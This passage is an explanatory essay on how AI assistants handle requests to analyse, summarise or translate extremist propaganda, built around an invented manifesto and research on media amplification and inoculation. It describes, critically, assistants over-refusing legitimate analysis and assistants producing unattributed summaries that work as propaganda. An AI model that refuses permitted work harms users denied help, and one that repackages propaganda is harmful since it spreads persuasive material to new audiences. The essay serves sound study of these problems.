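# How an AI assistant should help users analyse extremist propaganda without amplifying it

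## What people ask for, and the two ways an answer can go wrong

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and does writing tasks in ordinary language. People sometimes bring it extremist propaganda, which is material made to win support for a movement that justifies violence against a group of people or the removal of their rights. A historian may need help with an old pamphlet, a newspaper may need a speech translated into English by the evening, and a parent may have found something on a child's phone. They all want a substantive answer. But an explanation of propaganda has to include some of it, and users can share the answer, as a screenshot or a pasted paragraph, with people who never saw the question. This creates a risk of amplification, which is any increase in the reach, credibility, clarity or persuasive force of propaganda, whether or not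 anyone intended it.

### The Orrin League manifesto

Examples from real movements would put working propaganda back into circulation, so this one is invented. The Orrin League is an imaginary movement in an imaginary region that has too few homes. Its manifesto is six pages long, with the slogan "The Velish took your home" at the top of every page. The first two pages deal with rents and waiting lists, and most of the figures in them are correct. On the third, the League blames the shortage on the Velish, a small minority (also imaginary), and from there on it gives no figures. On the fourth, it scolds everyone else in the region for putting up with all this for too long. On the fifth, it praises a man who set fire to a Velish hostel and demands a law to bar the Velish from renting or owning a home. On the sixth, it asks readers to join, and to copy the manifesto and pass it on.

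Much of the propaganda's persuasive power comes from its correct figures. A reader who checks pages one and two will find that the figures are right, and may then trust page three even though nothing on it justifies that trust. An assistant that dismisses it all as lies will be wrong about a third of it, and the reader can check that too.

### Who asks, and for what

Suppose seven people open the same file. A researcher is comparing the League with older movements and needs the steps of its argument in order. A journalist is covering the fire at the hostel and has to decide which lines to print, if any. A teacher wants a short extract that sixteen-year-olds can take apart in a lesson. A content moderator has very little time and needs to know whether the file breaks the platform's rule against praising violence. Another reader saw the name in the news and is curious. A parent found the file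 on a son's laptop and mostly wants to know how alarmed to be. The seventh is someone the League has begun to win over, who may sound just like the curious reader when asking whether page three is true. A committed member of the League could also send any of these requests in the same words.

The tasks differ in how much of the League's message the answer repeats. If the moderator asks the assistant to classify the manifesto, the answer is a label and a reason, and repeats very little of the text. Explanation and criticism are in the assistant's own words, though they have to report the claims they examine. A summary is trickier, because it becomes a shorter manifesto unless the assistant keeps attributing the claims to the League. A quotation repeats the League's own words, and a translation reproduces all six pages for readers the League could not reach before. If the teacher asks for a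 made-up leaflet in the League's style for a class exercise, the assistant writes new propaganda.

A request to summarise, translate, classify or reformat text that the user supplies is a transformation request. Such a request can be harmful even though the user already has the text, because the answer may give them a version they don't have, such as a Spanish translation or a summary in five clear bullet points.

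### Where the definition is in dispute

The League is an easy case, because its authors praise arson. Real texts are often harder, and there is no agreed line.

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, which applies to England, is meant to keep departments from giving a platform, money or legitimacy to extremist groups. It covers promoting or advancing an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with any of three aims: to negate or destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms, to undermine or replace the country's liberal parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create a permissive environment for others to do either. Under the third aim, the government lists spreading propaganda that calls for such behaviour and providing an "uncritical platform" to extremists. The definition excludes lawful protest and simply holding a belief, whatever the belief.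 Intolerance has to mean active repression, not just strong dislike. Officials should look first at intention and, where that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months.

Page five of the manifesto meets this test fairly easily, but the test is much less useful for judging the person asking about the manifesto. An assistant often has only a single conversation to go on, rather than six months of conduct, and it cannot see the person's intention.

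J. M. Berger, who studies extremist movements, defines extremism in terms of group identity rather than the constitution. In *Extremism* (2018), he describes it as the belief that one's own group (the in-group) can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another (the out-group). Hostile action can range from verbal attacks to genocide, but the need for it must be unconditional. A political party that wants to beat its rivals is not normally extremist, because it can win without persecuting them. Disapproving of a religion is not extremist either, but demanding the arrest or deportation of all its followers is. By this definition, the League of the manifesto is extremist because it cannot have what it wants while the Velish keep their homes, whereas a League that only wanted more houses would be an ordinary pressure group.

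Berger's definition, unlike most others, also covers governments, so it counts the segregation laws of the American South as extremist. In a doctoral thesis, *The Social Construction of Extremism*, Berger (2024) argues that most existing definitions measure extremism by its distance from the mainstream, so a movement stops counting as extremist when it takes power, even if its beliefs haven't changed. If the Orrin League won an election and wrote page five into law, its manifesto would become a government publication, and an assistant using a mainstream-based definition might start to treat it as one. Berger also applies the idea to the present in The MIT Press Reader's *Anatomy of Extremism*, which is about the conduct of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, in Minnesota.

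The serious objection is that whoever decides what counts as extremism can use the label against dissent. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights impact of policies and practices aimed at preventing and countering violent extremism* (2020), the Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism raised this objection. The Rapporteur wrote that "extremism" has no basis in binding international law and, as a criminal category, is too vague for people to know what the law forbids. States had already listed non-violent groups, including climate campaigners, as extremist.

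Later events have added support for the objection. In the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a memorandum also known as NSPM-7, President Trump attributed recent assassinations and attacks on officials to organised campaigns. He named common threads behind them, including anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned that action on the memorandum could expose people with a broad range of disfavoured views to investigation. Criticism also came from outside the left. Protect Democracy's *New amicus brief criticizes NSPM-7-authorized surveillance* (2026) describes a court filing on behalf of groups, including the libertarian Cato Institute, that argue the memorandum "treats left-leaning political viewpoints as indicia of domestic terrorism".

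In Britain the worry has mostly been about Muslim organisations. AP's *The British government wants to define extremism* reports that critics of the 2024 definition feared for free speech if ministers could brand non-violent groups as extremist. Michael Gove, the minister responsible, had named several Muslim organisations that the government meant to hold to account under it, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government's new counter-extremism measures called 'Prevent on steroids'*. The Labour government that took power in July 2024 kept the wording, and in *Protecting What Matters*, published in March 2026, it promised to embed the definition across government. The general secretary of the Muslim Council of Britain told Middle East Eye that this was a repackaging of old, failed policies.

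One remedy is to define the label narrowly, by conduct. Ben Saul, the current Special Rapporteur, has proposed limiting the related word "terrorism" to criminal acts that intentionally cause death, serious injury or hostage-taking. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that several campaign groups replied, when the Human Rights Council debated the proposal in March 2026, that better wording alone would not stop the abuse. Algeria's delegate reminded the Council that the country's own liberation had once been labelled terrorism.

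The definition of extremist propaganda at the head of this section depends on what a movement justifies doing to a group of people, regardless of how far the movement is from the mainstream or what a government thinks of it. Anti-capitalism, a hard line on migration and a traditional view of the family all fall outside the definition unless their advocates justify violence against a group or the removal of its rights. This still leaves room for argument, because people disagree about what counts as a right and because the definition covers the leaflets of some liberation movements whose cause most readers now think was just.

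How much this matters depends on what the assistant does with the label. If it refuses to help with any text labelled extremist, every mistaken label denies users help with a legitimate political text. If it only takes more care over attribution and context, a mistake does the reader little harm. The assistant also doesn't have to use the word "extremist". It can state what the League demands for the Velish, and most readers will be able to judge those demands for themselves.

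### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a sentence and mentioning it. To use it is to assert it, and to mention it is to report that someone asserted it. When a League member paints "The Velish took your home" on a wall, that is use. Now suppose an assistant writes this:

> The slogan "The Velish took your home" turns a shortage into a theft, so the reader has a culprit before seeing any evidence.

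A keyword filter would find the same five words in both cases. The second quotes the slogan to explain how it works, without asserting it, which leaves a reader somewhat better prepared when they see it on a wall.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar rule for a different purpose. It gives quoted text no authority by default. If a user pastes in the manifesto and asks for a summary, the model should report the appeal on page six to copy it and pass it on, but should not act on that appeal. The rule keeps the model from following instructions in a document, but it does not protect a human reader, who may still find the quoted words persuasive.

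Mention can easily turn into use. Someone can crop the quotation marks out of a screenshot. A summary can also drift into use without quoting anything. For example, the first sentence opens with "the League claims", the second leaves it out, and by the fourth the assistant is explaining in its own voice what the Velish have done to the housing market.

### Too little and too much

An assistant can fail these people by giving them too little. The most obvious way is over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request. For example, the moderator pastes in the manifesto and asks which page breaks the rule on praising violence, and the assistant apologises and refuses. (Automated classifiers make a similar mistake when they wrongly flag text that only quotes or condemns hatred.) Dilution is harder to spot because the assistant does answer. The parent gets a warning, a remark that the document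 expresses hateful views about a minority, and some advice to consult reputable sources, but still does not know what the boy has been reading.

Such an answer leaves out things that a close reading would find. An analyst writing for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, studied one neo-Nazi tract and found that its author goes into far more detail about the failings of white people, and of other neo-Nazis, than about the minorities against whom he encourages violence. On page four of its manifesto, the League scolds its readers in the same way. The parent may well need to hear about that page most, since a boy who takes it to heart will feel like a coward until he does something. If the assistant refuses to help the person who is half won over, the League is left as the only party willing to discuss the manifesto with them.

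An assistant gives too much when its answer would work as propaganda if someone copied it out of the conversation. Suppose the journalist asks for a summary, and the assistant returns five punchy sentences that follow the League's order, cut the rambling, fix the grammar and don't attribute the claims. That summary is a better leaflet than the League's own. The journalist had a good reason to ask, but the copied text doesn't include it. This is amplification as defined above, even if nobody meant to help the League. The UK government, by contrast, counts an uncritical platform as extremism only where someone intentionally creates the permissive environment.

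Being unhelpful and amplifying propaganda are separate failures, and one answer can commit both. It might open with a long warning, skip the analysis, and then print pages three and five in full. An answer can also avoid both, because making it more useful to the researcher doesn't always help the League. Refusals are easier to notice than amplification. A moderator who gets a refusal knows at once and can complain, but if someone turns a summary into a leaflet a week later, the user and the developer may never find out. A developer who relies on complaints alone will therefore see mostly refusals.

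### What sets an assistant's behaviour

Several layers of control affect which of these answers a user gets. Developers train a model on examples and feedback, and some train it towards a specification, a written account of how the model should behave. OpenAI does this with the *Model Spec*, and acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its production models do not yet fully match it. The developer, or the business deploying the model, can also give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user writes. A moderation company could use the system prompt to explain that its staff will be pasting in violent propaganda, and a children's homework app could use it to ask for more restraint. In OpenAI's scheme, such instructions can change the model's defaults but cannot override its fixed rules. Developers also publish rules for users, and many run filters that are separate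 from the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids using its products to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism. It also mentions real-time safeguards that may block an output, and cautions that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. If a teacher gets no summary of the manifesto, the cause may be the model's training, a line in the school's system prompt, or a filter that reacted to the wording of page five, and these can look much the same to the teacher.

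## How reporting on and explaining propaganda can spread it

Most of the evidence on amplification comes from newspapers, television and social media, because journalists faced the problem long before AI assistants existed. A critical report can help a movement in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others. Some also depend on a mass audience, which an assistant answering one person doesn't have.

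### New audiences

A report can introduce people to propaganda they would otherwise never have come across. A fringe movement has few readers of its own, but if a national newspaper publishes an article condemning it, the movement gets free publicity among millions of people.

In *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Whitney Phillips (2018), a scholar of online culture, examined how American political reporting spread far-right propaganda. She interviewed 50 people who knew the news business closely, including reporters who had covered the far right around the 2016 election. Far-right users were filling social media with racist jokes and images that they could pass off as irony. Younger reporters who had spent their teens around 4chan, an anonymous forum, tended to write these up as funny and bizarre. Older reporters, and reporters from the groups under attack, tended to take them at face value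 and write with more alarm. The users got coverage either way, and if anyone called them violent bigots, they could answer that they were only trolling.

One of Phillips's examples is an explainer from Hillary Clinton's campaign. In September 2016 Donald Trump Jr. posted a picture of his father and several allies beside Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that white nationalists had taken up. The campaign's explainer, published in response, condemned the symbol but included the whole picture. Phillips considers the wider episode, including weeks of press coverage of Clinton's remarks about the "alt-right", a great victory for that movement, which few people had heard of before.

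Interviews are good evidence of how manipulators influenced reporters, but not of how many readers the coverage persuaded. Phillips also cites an analysis of news stories and Twitter links, which found that far-right outlets set the mainstream agenda but needed papers such as *The New York Times* to spread their messages. Even so, nobody can know what would have happened in 2016 without the coverage.

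Phillips's test for whether to cover a story starts with whether it has passed a tipping point, meaning it has already spread beyond the community where it began. If only its makers are sharing a meme, a report mostly helps them. Reporters should also ask whether the story has a social benefit, and whether anyone could use it to do harm, for example by attacking a source or imitating a crime. For false claims, one interviewee also asked whether readers would learn something from the debunking, such as how a rhetorical trick works, and whether they could do anything about it. If every answer is no, the story isn't worth running yet.

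Phillips advises reporters to ask whether the story absolutely requires the extremist's own words. If it does, they should explain the words' historical and ideological origins, keep coded phrases to a minimum and avoid adopting the movement's jargon. Phillips warns against publishing lists of the worst racist posts with little comment, because even a list compiled in disgust exposes more people to the posts. If an image has to appear, an editor can put the caption inside it so that the context is harder to crop out.

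### Strategic silence and the bin Laden letter

Donovan and boyd argue in *Stop the Presses?* that what the news media leave out can matter as much as what they cover. They call the use of editorial discretion for the public good "strategic silence", and apply the idea to American coverage of white violence and of suicide. In the 1960s, American Jewish organisations already had a similar policy, which they called quarantine, of urging newspapers to ignore George Lincoln Rockwell, the leader of the American Nazi Party.

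The argument against silence is that it leaves the subject to the propagandists. Phillips's interviewees made this point too, often right after listing the dangers of coverage. Worse information may fill the gap, or a less informed reporter may cover the story first. Silence also lets the ideology grow unchallenged and can even contribute to radicalisation. And nobody with an internet connection now needs newspapers the way Rockwell did.

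Both arguments came up in November 2023 over Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America", which justifies the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Guardian had published a full translation in November 2002, alongside a news article about the letter's circulation among Islamist extremists in Britain. In 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, TikTok users urged their followers to read the letter. Semafor reported that the Guardian's copy drew over 100,000 views within days. One user's video about reading the letter got 1.2 million views in less than 24 hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

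The Guardian took the text down on 15 November, according to the notice quoted in TheWrap's *The Guardian Deletes Osama bin Laden's 'Letter to America'* (2023). The newspaper explained that people were sharing the letter without the full context, and directed readers to the original news article. Some users saw the removal as censorship and grew more suspicious.

At that point the trend was still small. Michigan Public's *The story behind the Osama bin Laden videos on TikTok* (2023) reports fewer than 300 videos under the hashtag, with about 2 million views, while travel videos could get 137 million in a day. The next afternoon Yashar Ali, an influencer, posted a round-up of the videos on X. The post went viral, and the hashtag's views jumped to 13 million. TikTok then started removing videos in bulk, including some by critics of the letter. It also deleted a report by 404 Media about the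 Guardian's decision, giving "Violent Extremism" as the reason.

*Resurrecting the legacy of Osama bin Laden* (Ayad and Frances-Wright, 2023) reports a different count, 41 TikTok videos with more than 6.9 million views. It also reports that references to bin Laden on X rose from just over 5,000 to more than 230,000 between 14 and 16 November. Telegram channels linked to neo-Nazis archived the letter and shared the links.

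Ali's post and the Guardian's removal of the letter came about a day apart, so we can't use the view counts to separate their effects. The order of events is also unclear. TheWrap reports that TikTok users were recommending the letter before the Guardian deleted it, while Ayad and Frances-Wright describe users reading it aloud after the deletion. Many of the later viewers may also have gone to look because they were appalled.

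Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argued that removing a terrorist's long-public text turned it into "forbidden knowledge", and that the Guardian should have added context instead. Marco Bastos, a media lecturer, told Stars and Stripes that the Guardian had no good option, since leaving the letter up would also have fed the trend. For a text that was already famous, adding context seems better to me than deletion, but the Guardian did have context in a separate article, and people shared the letter without it.

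Charlie Winter, a specialist in jihadist propaganda, added that only a selective reading of the letter went viral. Its grievances about Western policy got much more attention than its justifications for killing civilians indiscriminately. A complete and accurate summary would probably have appealed to fewer people than the excerpts did.

### Borrowed legitimacy

Serious attention, even when hostile, can make a view seem respectable or common. Bolet and Foos (2025) tested this in survey experiments using real Sky News interviews with extreme-right activists from Britain and Australia, including Tommy Robinson, co-founder of the English Defence League, an anti-Islam street movement. They measured whether listeners agreed with extreme statements and how many other people the listeners thought agreed. According to the University of Essex (2025), hearing the activists on a media platform helped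 give the impression that their views were more widely held, even when the interviewer challenged their claims. These experiments are better evidence of cause than a survey of people's viewing habits, because the researchers decided who heard what, but they don't show whether the impression changes what people do.

Propagandists also select mainstream reports of attacks on a group and redistribute them. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) describes this as "hybrid propaganda". Earlier research had found that it played a key role in the radicalisation of offenders in Europe. The reports can be entirely accurate, like the housing figures in the Orrin League's manifesto.

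### Search terms and repetition

A reader who sees an unfamiliar extremist phrase in the news may well search for it. If hardly anyone outside the movement has written about it, the results will mostly be the movement's own pages. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd named such gaps "data voids" in 2018. The best-known example involves Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. Roof wrote that news of the Trayvon Martin case had led him to search for information about Black crime against white people, and that the first website to come up belonged to a white supremacist group.

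That is a killer's own account, and someone who types in such a phrase may already be looking for a particular answer. There is better evidence that coverage prompts searching in general. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite research in which online interest in terrorist groups rose when their attacks got more television coverage. Ayad and Frances-Wright report that YouTube searches for bin Laden rose 400% in the two days after 14 November. What people find depends on what else is online. A gap in material about a phrase can close quickly once reporters and encyclopaedias write about it.

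Repetition can affect even people who never look anything up. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, but not for the others. Psychologists usually attribute this to familiarity, which makes a statement easier to process and so makes it feel truer. In 2018 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect for false news headlines after a single earlier exposure, even when a label warned that fact-checkers disputed them. They found no such effect for utterly implausible statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square.

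Quoting "The Velish took your home" in order to refute it could therefore make it more believable. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested a version of this concern in 2020, in three experiments with 1,718 people, using false claims that were new to the participants. A week later, people who had read the claims with corrections did not, overall, hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither. So repeating a claim is probably safe if the correction stays with it. The experiments used claims of fact, though, and a slogan that gives people an enemy may have a different effect.

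### The Christchurch manifesto and its imitators

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Minutes before the attack, he posted a 74-page manifesto online and emailed it to politicians and newsrooms. He then streamed the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live, by Facebook's count, but the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, blocking most of them at upload.

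The manifesto mixed its ideology with in-jokes and false leads meant for reporters to take literally, much as Phillips had described a year before. New Zealand banned it within days. In Britain, the news site MailOnline briefly let readers download all of it. Supporters translated it, and in August 2019 the investigative group Bellingcat reported on Russian and Ukrainian versions, including a printed Ukrainian edition.

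Several later attackers named the Christchurch killer as an inspiration. One murdered a woman at a synagogue in Poway, California, six weeks after the Christchurch attack. In August 2019 another killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in an attack on Latin Americans, and wrote that he hadn't considered them a target until he read the Christchurch manifesto. The man who killed ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 said he had gone from a clip of the Christchurch video to the full recording and the manifesto, and he copied passages of the manifesto into his own. According to The Trace (2023), the FBI then warned that the wide distribution of the Buffalo attacker's writings could lead to copycats.

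These statements are stronger evidence than a likeness between two attacks, but they don't prove that the manifesto made anyone violent, since people already drawn to violence look for such material. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026), which builds on work by the criminologist Ray Surette, makes this point about the killing of children by mothers with psychosis. In this account, published crimes mostly give a method, target or timing to people whose motivation came from elsewhere. The El Paso attacker's claim about his choice of target fits this account quite well.

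*Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers* reports that most killers who acknowledged role models were drawn to the earlier perpetrators themselves rather than learning from them how to attack. If that is right, an admiring portrait of an attacker may do harm even if it leaves out the technical details of the attack.

### Contagion and exposure studies

Researchers have also looked for imitation in the timing of attacks. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, analysed 232 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four dead, and 188 school shootings from 1998 to 2013. Their model gives each day a baseline number of expected attacks, then adds a temporary increase after every attack:

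> expected attacks today = baseline + N × (the sum, over all past attacks, of a weight that shrinks with time)

N is the average number of further attacks that one attack sets off, and the effect of each attack fades exponentially. For the 176 mass killings with guns, the best estimate of N was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.56, and the effect lasted 13 days on average. There were about 0.06 such killings on an average day, and the model adds roughly 0.02 on the day after one. For school shootings, N was 0.22.

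Towers and colleagues had suspected that news coverage was a cause, but they did not measure it. They acknowledge that they tested only for a pattern in time, however it arose. Attacks close together in time were no closer together geographically, which is consistent with the influence of national news. Attacks can also cluster for other reasons. For example, the criminologist James Alan Fox pointed out to The Trace that school shootings happen only when school is in session.

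Other researchers found no contagion in similar data. Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the real clusters with 500 simulations using random dates and found no evidence of a short-term effect. Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson, in *Random Acts of Violence?*, found that 323 mass killings up to October 2016 appeared to be spread evenly over time. Towers replied that some failed replications had grouped the data into bins, which her method did not do. In a 2018 follow-up, her team found that the original model predicted several years of new data well.

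Two groups measured coverage, and they disagree. Fox and colleagues found that public mass shootings led to a surge of news but that the news did not lead to more shootings. Michael Jetter and Jay Walker, in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), used a natural experiment. When disasters elsewhere in the world kill many people, ABC's evening news has less time for shootings, for reasons unrelated to potential shooters. If fewer shootings follow, the missing coverage is a likely cause. In an early version of the paper, they found that coverage increased shootings over the next four to ten days. The Trace gives the period as up to a month in the published version. This method provides better evidence of cause than a pattern in timing, provided that distant disasters don't affect shootings in some other way.

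These studies don't settle the question of manifestos, because they count attacks and news items, not readers of a text. Their time windows are also short. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) cites research on copycat shooters in which nearly 80% attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. A model that tests for a two-week effect would not detect any of the three Christchurch imitators described above.

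The broadest evidence on exposure to the propaganda itself is the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, which covers 4 experimental and 49 observational studies. In the experiments, a single exposure to radicalising material raised support for radical violence by 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.03 to 0.19). In the observational studies, people who came across radical content online without seeking it or engaging with it were somewhat more likely to support such violence (a correlation of 0.24) and to have taken part in it (0.23). Active engagement with the content had a correlation of 0.28 with taking part. Ordinary television viewing had almost no correlation with support (0.01).

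A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people. It also can't establish whether the content changed them or they looked for it because they had already changed. The reviewers judged most of the studies low quality. The experiments are closer to how people use an assistant, since most users will see one answer about one text. They suggest little effect on the average reader, but a very small number of readers could still be strongly affected.

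### Repackaging

Much extremist writing is long, badly organised or in a language that most potential recruits can't read. Anyone who shortens, tidies or translates it makes it accessible to more people. Volunteers evidently thought translating the Christchurch manifesto was worth many hours of work, and an AI model could now do the same work in minutes.

The closest experiment on persuasion used covert propaganda from foreign influence campaigns, not extremist texts. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested articles on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people agreed with an article's main claim without reading it, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. When a person edited the prompts or picked the best outputs, the AI versions were about as persuasive as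 the originals. Today's models write far better than GPT-3. The experiment shows that AI text can persuade, but it didn't test whether summarising a text makes it more persuasive.

Extremists already use these tools. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, reported archiving about 5,000 AI-generated items from extremist channels and described the activity as early experimentation. In 2024 Islamic State supporters released news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, documented AI-made English versions of Hitler's speeches on major platforms. These examples show demand for repackaging but give little indication of how many people the results have won over.

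### What carries over to a private conversation

If the journalist asks an assistant about the Orrin League's manifesto in a private chat, there is little risk of the answer bringing the League a new audience, because the journalist already knows of the League and nobody else sees the answer. The risk returns if the assistant brings up the League unasked, such as when a tenant asks why rents are rising. It also returns if the assistant answers in public, as Grok does when it replies to users on X.

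An AI assistant can also lend the League legitimacy, because a user can post that "even the AI" accepts its figures. This differs from the effect of a studio interview, which can suggest that the League is popular. Bolet and Foos's experiments didn't involve an AI, so they don't show how much this would matter.

Search terms in an answer are a risk only if they are new to the user. A parent who pastes in the manifesto already has the League's name and slogan, but a tenant asking a general question about housing may not. An assistant that searches the web can also encounter a data void itself. If only the League has written about a phrase it invented, the assistant may base its explanation on the League's pages, and the user may not notice how one-sided the sources are.

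Judging by the correction experiments, reading a slogan once more alongside its refutation is unlikely to do much harm. A private answer also doesn't make an attacker famous. But an admiring profile could strongly affect a user who is already fixated on an attacker, such as the man who burned the hostel. Such users are rare, and studies of news coverage can't show how they respond to an assistant.

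Repackaging carries over completely, since the journalist can share a five-sentence summary from a private chat with anyone.

Small effects also add up, because more than a billion people use AI. Suppose, using invented rates to show the scale, that one in 100,000 of them asked about the manifesto in a year and that users posted one in every hundred answers. There would be 10,000 answers, of which 100 would become public. A model that tends to drop attributions will do so in many of the 10,000, whereas an editor's lapse affects one article. But the benefits add up in the same way, and a fair estimate of the harm would exclude anything users would have read or written without the assistant.

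For many transformation requests, the answer adds little because the user already has the text, and this is a common argument for helping with such requests freely. A label and a reason, for example, save the moderator time without helping the League. But the argument fails when the user needs a translation to read the text at all, and it ignores anyone the user shares the answer with. If the journalist posts the five sentences, they may reach people who would never have opened a six-page manifesto.

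Extremists can also make their own summaries, using models that anyone can download. That is a good reason to help the researcher and the parent, since refusing them would barely slow down a committed member of the League. It doesn't justify writing a leaflet for the journalist, who never wanted one. A summary that says "the League claims" in each sentence is just as useful for the article and harder for anyone else to pass off as fact.

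## Inoculation: whether a refuted sample of propaganda protects the reader

In the experiments by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, a false claim did little harm when it appeared with its correction. Inoculation researchers think a small, refuted sample of propaganda can also protect people, by making them harder to persuade when they later encounter real propaganda.

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He compared it to vaccination: a weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies, and a weakened argument prompts a person to think of counter-arguments. The idea grew out of research on two-sided messages, which include the opposing case as well as one's own. *Preempting Performance Challenges* notes that such messages had made people more resistant to persuasion. McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that almost nobody disputes,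 such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People had never had to defend these beliefs, so a first attack could easily shake them.

An inoculation message starts with a warning that somebody is going to try to change the reader's mind. Psychologists call this the threat, and it is meant to make people realise that their view is open to attack. Then comes a weakened version of the argument, followed by its refutation. A message against the manifesto might read like this:

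> Someone may soon tell you that the Velish caused the housing shortage, and this argument has persuaded plenty of sensible people. Those who make it usually start with true figures about rents, then blame the Velish without giving any figures. The Velish rent one home in fifty, so the waiting list would be nearly as long without them.

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of 41 inoculation experiments. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) give the average effect as 0.43 standard deviations in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*. This measure, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. So the theory had a respectable record before anyone tried it on violent extremism.

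### One claim or a whole technique

A refutation can deal with only one claim. The figure of one home in fifty refutes the claim on page three of the manifesto, but it doesn't help when the League's next leaflet blames the Velish for hospital queues. The alternative is to expose the technique, which here is to describe a real problem accurately and then name a culprit without evidence. Someone who learns to notice that step could also spot it in the hospital leaflet or in another movement's propaganda.

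There is some evidence that lessons about technique carry over from one subject to another. John Cook and colleagues warned people about "fake experts", using the tobacco industry's campaign against the medical consensus on smoking as their example. The warning made people more resistant to the same trick in arguments about climate change, even though it hadn't exposed any fake experts on that subject.

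Training people to react to propaganda techniques could also make them suspicious of honest people, who use many of the same ones. A charity's appeal about homelessness stirs emotion, and a tenants' union may quote rent figures and then blame landlords, perhaps correctly.

Inoculation can also be passive, where people read or watch a refutation that someone else has prepared, or active, where they do some of the work themselves, for instance in a quiz or a game. If the protection comes from having counter-arguments ready, as McGuire thought, then practice in producing them ought to help. A teacher could give the class a list of the manifesto's flaws, or give them a paragraph from it and ask them to find the claims that lack evidence.

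### The experiments on extremist material

Kurt Braddock, a communication researcher, ran the first such test on extremist propaganda. *Vaccinating Against Hate* (Braddock, 2019) describes the experiment, in which 357 Americans read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. About three quarters of them first read an inoculation message from either a researcher or a former extremist. The rest first read a control message.

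Braddock had presented the figures a year earlier in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*. Inoculated participants rated the extremist group as less credible than controls did (averaging 46.8 against 56.5) and expressed less intention to support it (35.4 against 45.0). Each gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. Inoculated participants also argued more against the propaganda, but the difference in anger was small enough to be chance. Neither the source of the message nor whether the propaganda was left-wing or right-wing made a detectable difference.

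Braddock explains the result mainly by reactance, the irritation people feel when they notice someone trying to steer them. In his statistical model, inoculation was linked to the intention to support the group only indirectly, through greater reactance and lower credibility. This explanation is plausible, but the model can't prove the order of events because participants reported everything in the same survey.

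Braddock's messages rebutted the specific claims that participants were about to read, so the protection may have been narrow. Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, made this point and tested a broader approach on 591 adults in Britain. Half watched a five-minute animation about the techniques of hasty generalisation, appeals to emotion, and polarisation (playing up the differences between groups). The animation used generic political examples and never mentioned Islam. The other half watched a video about bitcoin and the origin of money. Everyone then watched either an Islamophobic or an Islamist video that the researchers had made using those techniques.

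Participants who had seen the animation rated the extremist video as less reliable (1.95 against 2.30 on a five-point scale), agreed with it less (2.67 against 2.92 on a six-point scale) and said they were less likely to share it (1.44 against 1.64 out of five). These differences are about 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations. The same animation worked about equally well against both kinds of video, which is the most encouraging result in this group of studies. But the drop in support for the video's ideas, from 25.6 to 21.5 out of 100, was not quite statistically significant.

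In a test closer to real behaviour, participants also chose what to watch next from a mock YouTube sidebar of five videos, ranging from harmless to extreme. The animation had no effect on their choice. Lewandowsky and Yesilada suggest that people may not have seen the five titles as a scale of extremity, and that may be right. The test videos were also milder than actual extremist videos, with fewer negative words. The experiment doesn't show how well the animation would protect viewers against a skilled propagandist.

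Saleh and colleagues tried active inoculation with a 15-minute game called *Radicalise*. The player acts as chief recruitment officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, an absurd organisation that wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. The player must pick a vulnerable person on social media, gain their trust, cut them off from friends and family, and push them into a crime. In the trial, 135 British adults played this game and 156 played Tetris.

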